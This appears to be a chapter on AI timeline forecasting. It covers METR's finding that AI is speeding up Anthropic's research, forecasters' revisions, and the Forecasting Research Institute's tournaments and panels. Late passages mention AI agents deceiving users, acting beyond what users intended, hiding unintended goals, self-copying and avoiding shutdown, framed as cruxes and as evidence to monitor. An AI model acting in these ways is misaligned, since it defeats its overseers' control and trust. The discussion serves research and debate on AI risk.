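For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a METR team studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team had access to performance data for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

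Five days later, on 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027. It defined this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

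The new forecast was a large change for all of them. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029 at 50%. Lifland's forecast had changed more, since he had given only a 10% chance of the automated coder, an easier milestone, by June 2027.

From METR's figures the group calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster, which is about what 2 to the power 0.8 gives. In August even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues stated this themselves, near the top of the post. They then tried several ways of forecasting the superhuman researcher:

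| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgment about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the model's runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These methods are less independent than they look, because most of them rely on figures from Anthropic.

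An estimate that a model had given less than 4% could mean that the model was wrong or that the estimate was. Suppose METR would arrive at a figure this high 80% of the time if the true speed-up were at least 1.7, and 20% of the time if it were smaller. By Bayes' rule, someone who fully trusted the August model should then give a speed-up of at least 1.7 a probability of

$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.8}{0.04 \times 0.8 + 0.96 \times 0.2} \approx 14\%$$

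The group was much surer than that, so it must have lost most of its confidence in the model, which was reasonable because the model was new and untested. But the last method in the table uses the same model and keeps only the runs to which the model had assigned a very low probability. The group looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no firm conclusions, and it warned that it had published quickly and might have made mistakes.

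According to Lorica, the acceleration could be between 1.1 and 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot narrow this range and have to take METR's independent judgment largely on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) described what was missing as far as it could, and added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

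Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first but had second thoughts within weeks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) pointed out that METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training but not in the power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and raising it to twice its trend level could by itself speed up progress by a factor of 1.24.

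Tadepalli also doubted the informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that the company should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Tadepalli's other main objection was that AI could automate AI research and still be slow to master other fields, where data may be hard to collect. METR's findings have no bearing on how quickly AI would master those fields, but the forecast of AI that can do all white-collar work depends on it.

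### What clouds the record

The newspapers that misread the January forecasts treated 2027 as a confident prediction, compared that modal year with a new median, and attributed dates to Kokotajlo that came from Lifland's settings on the group's website. Comparing the 2027 in the title with Lifland's median of January 2035 gives a delay of eight years, more than twice as far as either author's median had moved. The authors conceded that they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently, and they changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings.

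The milestones have also changed. Kokotajlo's 2030 in the first table was the date of a "point of no return", and in November 2023 he was forecasting when AI could do 99% of remote jobs. In 2025 the group's main forecasts were for the superhuman coder. For most of 2026 they were for the automated coder, and in November they were for the superhuman researcher. The group had a sensible reason for each new milestone, and it publishes definitions. But the forecast moved by more than the difference between "mid-2028" in April and "2027" in November, because the second date is for a harder achievement.

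Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Forecasters will therefore have to rely more on surveys and on what companies choose to disclose.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Until August 2026 the group had not decided whether it was forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen without intervention. Its documents implied that it had allowed for government action, but some authors had assumed there would be none. It then chose to forecast a world in which AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Older and newer medians are therefore not strictly comparable, and part of the move towards earlier dates may come from the new assumption.

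On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The August forecasts assumed that AI would be developed as fast as was feasible, so on a strict reading they no longer applied. The November forecast is less easily invalidated because it assumes only that there is no *substantial* deliberate slowdown. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, so it should hardly affect the scoring. But if every leading company halted for six months and no superhuman researcher had appeared by the end of 2027, the group could blame the halt, sceptics could say that the forecast had been wrong all along, and nobody could tell which was right.

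The group could reduce this problem by stating in advance what counts as substantial and how likely it is. Suppose it gave a 60% chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 without a slowdown, 10% with one, and a 30% chance of a slowdown. The overall forecast would be

$$0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 10\% = 45\%$$

Anyone could score that number at the end of 2027, whatever the companies did. Someone should probably calculate it anyway, because Lifland and colleagues used the same post to call for an industry-wide pause. If they persuade people, their conditional forecast will never be tested, which is the same problem the engineers who warned about the dam faced.

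### Other forecasters in 2025 and 2026

Most prominent forecasters who have published at least two dated AGI forecasts moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Amodei, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs later, and the combined forecast on Metaculus also moved later. The writer Benjamin Todd was a rare exception who moved his earlier. In the first four months of 2026, everyone in this set who revised a forecast moved it earlier. The forecasters define AGI differently, and some changed their definitions between forecasts, so the direction of each revision is more reliable than its size.

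Some forecasters explained in detail what they had got wrong. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps including a time horizon of eight hours by August. Progress had been somewhat faster than usual, with horizons doubling about every 135 days compared with about 210 historically, but there had been no large jump. When later evidence pointed to faster progress, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that AI's time horizon was about twenty times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks, not about four times longer, as an earlier post had estimated.

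The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed position more abruptly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote on 13 November that earlier in the year he would probably have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cited AI's rapid progress in fields where answers are easy to check, above all mathematics, and METR's findings at Anthropic. He was recalling his earlier forecast from memory, and the Japanese survey of the July 2025 prophecy found that memories of past beliefs are not very reliable.

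Others revised their forecasts less, or not at all. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that within a year there could be a superintelligence able to overthrow the government if nobody slowed down. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reported on 27 November that the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves itself beyond any human expert, before 2029. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, so serious forecasts still vary widely.

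### Evidence or fashion

When many people change their minds in the same direction at the same time, they may be responding to the same evidence or to one another. Testing how much a forecaster's probabilities move could help detect people who follow each swing of opinion, but it requires a series of probabilities for one fixed question, and the group's record consists mostly of medians for changing milestones. We can roughly estimate the chance Kokotajlo gave AGI of arriving before 2030. In August 2025 it was 50%, because his median was the end of 2029. The other percentages below are guesses from his medians.

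| Date | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Chance of AGI before 2030 | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2027 | 70% | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 65% | 0.0025 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 50% | 0.0225 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 45% | 0.0025 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 55% | 0.0100 |
| November 2026 | Earlier still | 85% | 0.0900 |

The squared changes in the forecast add up to about 0.13, mostly from November. A rational forecaster who starts at 70% should expect a total of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, by the time the answer is known, so the forecast has not moved too much so far. If AGI has not arrived by 2030, the fall from 85% to zero will add more, up to 0.72 if it happens all at once.

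The order of Kokotajlo's revisions is slightly more suspicious, because long runs in one direction suggest that a forecaster is taking in the news too slowly. From February 2025 he moved his forecast later four times in a row and then sooner three times in a row. If the direction of each revision were as random as a coin toss, seven revisions would change direction at most once about 11% of the time. That is not very unlikely, and median forecasts tend to drift later anyway.

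The reasons people gave are better evidence. In 2025 AI failed to make the jump that some had thought possible, and in early 2026 METR measured faster progress. Revenue growth, which does not depend on any forecaster's opinion, also sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The growth rate might level off, since it rose partly because Anthropic, which was growing tenfold a year, had become a larger share of the total. Even so, people who had ignored each other entirely would have had reason to revise in these directions.

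These forecasters influenced one another. Lifland revised his forecast in 2024 partly because of the people around him, and Kokotajlo relied partly on the opinions of Lifland and Greenblatt to estimate how fast uplift was growing in 2026. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write the November essay. Learning from well-informed colleagues is sensible, but it makes agreement among them weaker evidence than it looks. If five forecasters bring their dates forward after reading METR's assessment, an outsider should not treat their revisions as five independent assessments.

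Critics of the November revisions had nearly opposite complaints. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the revisions were roughly in the right direction but overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months. Tadepalli thought people were revising their forecasts too fast and found it suspicious that the updates all went one way. Both could be right about different people. Someone who had discounted the companies' statements had reason to revise their forecast when an outsider confirmed those statements, though perhaps not by as much as Patel did.

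These changes would be easier to judge if more forecasters had stated beforehand what they expected METR to find. The AI Futures Project could measure its own surprise because it had published a model in August from which anyone could work out the probability of a 1.7-fold speed-up. But it had not said how it would respond to a surprising result, and decided that within five days of METR's publication.

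## Tournaments and expert panels on AI risk

The best-known AI forecasters influence one another, so it helps to ask many people from different backgrounds the same questions and keep their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, has done this since 2022. It has also studied whether people who disagree about AI risk can persuade each other.

### The persuasion tournament

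The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters. They estimated the chances of global disasters by 2100 and of dozens of shorter-term outcomes. They first made forecasts alone, then revised them over later stages in teams, where they read and criticised one another's written reasons.

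*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, the proposal that preceded the tournament, called for a new kind of contest that would still hold people to account for short-term accuracy. Because nobody can pay a forecaster in 2022 for being right about 2100, the organisers needed other incentives for the distant questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, they paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and to people who accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. The second bonus is based on the assumption that the best way to guess what careful people will conclude is to work through the question carefully, but it could also reward someone who just knows the prevailing opinion.

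These were the median forecasts for the period to 2100:

| Event | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Some later blamed the format. One said comment threads were too slow for such complicated subjects, and another recalled waiting more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous teammates. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

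In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest a less flattering explanation, which is that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on distant questions, where no result would embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. A more charitable explanation is that most of the arguments about AI were available before June 2022, so people who had already weighed them had no reason to change their forecasts on hearing them again. That fits the experts better than the superforecasters, many of whom knew little about AI.

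The numbers may also be less reliable than they look. In a separate survey, members of the public who gave the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Others, who saw examples of unlikely events such as death by lightning and then answered in odds, had a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. An employee of the institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less easily swayed, but the tournament had not tested this.

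The two camps' forecasts of extinction differed eightfold, but they agreed much more about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 for reducing such risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### The accuracy check

By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these outcomes with the forecasts. Four of the 38 questions concerned AI progress. Three were about language models' performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was about a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

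| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Suppose an outsider had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress. The experts gave each outcome a probability two to four times higher than the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, Bayes' rule would multiply the ratios:

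$$2.3 \times 3.5 \times 2.2 \times 3.7 \approx 65$$

The outsider should then favour the experts by 65 to one. But the outcomes are far from independent, because the rapid improvement of language models probably drove all of them. An outsider who counts them as a single surprise should favour the experts by about three to one.

The superforecasters did better on climate technology, where both groups were too hopeful. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The formulas did well partly because many questions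 were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

The institute also checked whether people's short-run accuracy was related to their forecasts of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The tournament found no sign that skill at forecasting the next few years carries over to forecasting extinction. For a group deciding how seriously to take AI catastrophe, this finding matters more than any of the scores, because both sides of the debate assume that it does when they appeal to track records. A sceptic can argue for deferring to the superforecasters' 0.38% because they earned their name in the Good Judgment Project, while someone more worried can argue for the experts' 3% because the experts were less surprised by AI.

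The test was weak, though. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and questions that nearly everyone answers well cannot distinguish good forecasters from poor ones. The 38 questions also covered topics as different as hydrogen prices and language models. Skill on AI questions alone might be a better guide to views on AI risk, but four questions whose outcomes depended on much the same surprise are too few to tell.

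### What would change each side's mind

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time for each. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the project, an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI risk, recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by members of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

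Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Over eight weeks the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little influence even on the concerned group's change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

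Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. Both gave about a 90% chance that powerful AI, defined as AI that outperforms humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, would arrive by 2100. They differed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. One sceptic wrote that they thought their group considered a 1% risk high.

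The institute then asked both groups to find *cruxes*, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their forecasts the most. Its example of a good crux for a concerned participant has a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower that person's forecast from 25% to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. These figures obey the rule that the expected revision is zero:

$$0.2 \times 6.2\% + 0.8 \times 29.7\% = 25\%$$

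Such a statement is a numerical test set in advance. Ehrlich and Simon had agreed only on who would pay, whereas a participant in this project could write down how much each result would change their forecast. People may not revise their forecasts that much in 2030, however. The political experts Tetlock studied generally revised theirs less than their own figures required.

The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments had not persuaded the sceptics, but they said a real demonstration would shift their views. The concerned group would worry less if no such ability had appeared after years of progress. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer should on average shrink the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to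 about 21.5, a reduction of only 5%.

That is a small result for eight weeks' work, but the institute points out that a single question could hardly do much better. People who already knew of an observation likely to settle their dispute would probably disagree less to begin with. Apart from this crux, the two lists had little in common. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about progress in making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Economic growth and many of the usual tests of AI ability, which supply most of the news about AI, were poor cruxes for both groups.

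Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. The institute thinks they would mostly treat a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, although it could not rule out that they would simply defer to their peers. If members of a group all wait for one another to change their minds, the group may revise its forecasts late and all at once.

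In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. They produced 75 questions whose answers would change the experts' views of AI risk.

### A panel that answers again

Most surveys of experts ask different people each time, so a change in the median may reflect who replied. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute started in the summer of 2025, surveys the same people repeatedly. It includes computer scientists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, economists, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The first results, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), showed that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty contributed about equally to the spread of forecasts. Nearly all of those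 forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies predicted.

The panel repeated a question for the first time in April and May 2026, nine months after first asking it. The question used a ten-level scale on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panelists spread their probabilities over the level that AI would reach by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected level among people who answered both times:

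| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, and by 2026 the two groups spread their probabilities over the top levels in nearly the same way. Four months of argument in the 2022 tournament had hardly moved either group, but nine months of news about AI moved both in the same direction. Individual participants varied, with 15% raising their expected level by more than a full point and 11% lowering it by as much. No one will know until 2040 whether the revisions improved the forecasts.

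The panel also gave dates for AGI, which the question defined as affordable AI that outperforms a professional in the top 10% at nearly all the tasks of every desk job. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that it existed. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the median date is roughly 2057, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% and the overall probability reaches 50% (0.8 × 0.625).

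One of the panel's near-term forecasts was nearly met while the survey was still open. Experts expected the best AI to have an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of 2026. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### A question that the panel may have misread

The first LEAP report said the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI would, for example, outperform any human software engineer. But the survey had asked experts what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for what had happened. Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the difference, and the blogger titotal, who had earlier examined the code behind *AI 2027*, persuaded the institute that it mattered.

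A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. The expert thinks that 90% of panelists would recognise it if it came, and that 10% would choose "rapid" even if it did not. The best answer to the survey's question is then

$$0.2 \times 90\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 26\%$$

An expert with exactly the same opinion of AI who trusted the panel completely would answer 20%. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* raises a more serious worry, that respondents probably answered several different questions. The scenarios took up three and a half pages, and a superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question.

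About three weeks after publication, the institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It could not correct the answers, because no one knows which question each person had in mind. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal accepted this. Karger also defended the strange wording, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, so a direct question could never be scored, while votes can be counted. titotal suggested asking both questions, so that the direct one would show what experts believe and the other could be scored.

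Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario included robots that could unload a dishwasher in some homes. The survey offered nothing slower, so rewording the report could not resolve this objection. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

### Forecasts that were too slow

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked readers to forecast 2025. The 421 who took part were mostly early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, compared their median forecasts with the results:

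| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

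Respondents predicted the test scores well, apart from Cybench, but predicted revenue badly. The survey's starting figure for revenue was several months old, but Epoch AI calculated that an up-to-date figure and growth of two to three times a year would still have given a forecast of only about $19 billion. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. As in the persuasion tournament, a year of results could not show which camp had the better view of the long run.

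A broader group, researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, has been slower to expect progress. Katja Grace surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. A year later they said 2025, although AI could arguably do it already, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Between those two surveys, their median date for AI that could do every task better than humans moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

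This group's answers also depend on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in the 2023 survey the median date for "full automation of labor" was more than 69 years after the median for human-level machine intelligence. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The researchers surveyed may have imagined a world that keeps some human workers by choice, or they may not have thought carefully about the questions. People usually quote a single median date from this survey, which hides the discrepancy.

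The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, whose results were released in 2026, expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites this as the clearest miss in a comparison of several groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that whatever they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

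Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, included his own forecasts. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most panelists expected, and it reached 94% in September. He had given a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. Todd attributed his early errors to assuming that progress would slow halfway back to its older trend.

Todd chose which forecasts to compare and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was quite possible, so he is not a neutral judge. The company leaders' predictions were loosely worded, so he could fit the rule of six to eighteen months only after seeing the results. Still, the panel forecasts were dated and public, and anyone can repeat the main comparisons. These comparisons do not show that people underestimate everything about AI. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment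 or economic growth by now, and the early predictions in *AI 2027* were too fast.

### What averaging can correct

A panel's median tends to be more accurate than most of its members, because some of their errors cancel. In the persuasion tournament, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, as the Forecasting Research Institute found, though even the medians did not beat trend extrapolation. Suppose each person's error has a part that everyone shares, with standard deviation *s*, and a part of their own, with standard deviation *t*. The error of an average of *n* people is then

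$$\sigma = \sqrt{s^2 + \frac{t^2}{n}}$$

If the error that forecasters share and the error particular to each of them are both typically ten percentage points, one forecaster is typically off by 14 points and an average of 100 forecasters by ten. Adding a thousand more forecasters would make almost no difference. The forecasts about mathematics seem to have had a large shared error, since experts, superforecasters and Todd all expected much slower progress than occurred.

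The headline number also depends on whom the organisers recruit. If a panel has eleven sceptics with forecasts near 0.12% and eleven concerned people with forecasts near 20%, the median falls between the two groups, where perhaps nobody's forecast lies. With three more sceptics, the median becomes a sceptic's forecast. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts' median partly reflects where the organisers found them. The institute reports the groups separately, which is more useful than any single average.

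For a group that expects catastrophe, the range of answers may be more useful than the median. A researcher whose colleagues all give AI a 20% chance of ending civilisation can learn from a panel that other people put the chance at about 0.1% after 80 hours of study, and can read their reasons. Charles Laughead, by contrast, heard from almost no one in Dorothy Martin's house who both understood the prophecy and doubted it.

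The next batch of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. The institute will also check again whether more accurate forecasters hold different views of long-run risk, this time using forecasts made eight years ahead. A clear link would give outsiders some reason to prefer one group's estimate of extinction risk, though this assumes that forecasting 2030 accurately takes similar skills to forecasting 2100.

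## Whether forecasts of AI catastrophe can be tested

People who expect AI to end in disaster think that AI far more capable than humans will arrive, perhaps within a few years, and that humans will then lose control of it. Benchmarks, time horizons and company revenue show fairly quickly whether a forecast of AI's abilities was too fast or too slow, but they help little in judging the danger. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone and someone who expects it to cure most diseases could make identical forecasts of next year's test scores.

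Both also expected the world to get through 2025. A year without catastrophe, while AI is not yet powerful enough to cause one, is therefore not evidence for either over the other. This helps explain why the sceptics and the concerned experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration could agree that powerful AI was coming but still disagree widely about whether it would be fatal.

### The comparison with apocalyptic religion

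In the book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci argued that popular writing about robots and AI follows the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which the present world is confining, a great break is near, and afterwards people live in perfected bodies in a better place. For futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, that new life meant moving human minds into machines. Geraci's subjects looked forward to the break, but later critics have made the same comparison with people who dread it.

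Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that forecasts of AI catastrophe cannot be tested. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they note that their critics think this will destroy the world. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AI systems preferences that nobody chose, and that a superintelligence would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They add that engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to win a fight with humanity, but the methods must then work at the first attempt on AI that would win.

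Barnett and colleagues object that this theory makes no testable predictions about the AI systems that exist. When a chatbot is friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares say its makers trained it to sound friendly. By that reasoning, Barnett and colleagues argue, we could suspect a coworker who brings in home-made cookies of planning to poison everyone. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, or how easily companies would make them behave well, but afterwards maintained that their theory had always allowed for both. They call the method "more theology than science" because it consists of long chains of reasoning, told through parables, about beings that do not exist, and ends in a choice between success and extinction. They would not call belief in a flat Earth theological, though it is false, because it at least starts from observation.

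Forecasts of human extinction are also hard to test because nobody would survive to score them if they came true. The only result anyone could record is that extinction has not happened yet.

The charge that the theory absorbs any evidence is the most serious, because Yudkowsky insists that evidence cannot count in only one direction. But he and Soares can treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence against alien goals without breaking that rule. Suppose a chatbot with alien goals would behave well in 95% of tests and a harmless one in 99%. Good behaviour then multiplies the odds of alien goals by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and bad behaviour multiplies them by 0.05/0.01, or 5. To use this defence, they would have to estimate the percentages before seeing the test results and accept that many good results would together be stronger evidence against alien goals, if the tests were at all independent.

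### Replies to the critics

A forecast of AI catastrophe can resemble a prophecy and still be true. The long record of failed prophecies is also weaker evidence against such forecasts than it seems, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction. But the resemblance gives outsiders a reason to check whether people who believe these forecasts make the same mistakes as prophetic groups, such as scoring their own predictions.

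Some defenders reply that the argument does imply events people can look for before any catastrophe. If it is right, AI systems should sometimes pursue goals their makers did not intend, more capable systems should do this more effectively and hide it better, and safety training that works on weak systems should fail on stronger ones. In its June progress report, METR (2026) kept measurements of ability separate from a log of misbehaviour. It charted each incident by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what the user intended. If agents became much more capable over several years while the incidents became rarer and milder, people who expect doom should lower their forecasts, and they could say now how large a decline would persuade them.

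The belief that everything will be fine is also hard to test. Someone who holds it must expect that AI will never become powerful enough to threaten humanity, that governments will stop it, that its goals will be harmless, or that people will catch and shut down systems with harmful goals. Barnett and colleagues rely on gradual progress, in which engineers notice each problem and correct it before the next generation. If they are right, the same kind of incident should not keep recurring in stronger models, so observers can also look for that.

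However, if the available evidence barely favors either side on whether AI will cause catastrophe, it justifies only being unsure. A person who puts the probability at 95% or at 0.01% needs some other support for that number.

### When doubters leave

People who worry about AI have also worried about becoming a closed group. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) compares groups to a gas that physicists cool by letting its fastest atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. It suggests that after an embarrassing shock a group's most sceptical members leave first, so the remaining members are more extreme on average even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose five of ten members are 90% sure of a catastrophe and five are 50% sure, for an average of 70%. If three of the doubters leave, the average rises to 79%. The remaining members then hear mostly one side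 and may become more certain themselves.

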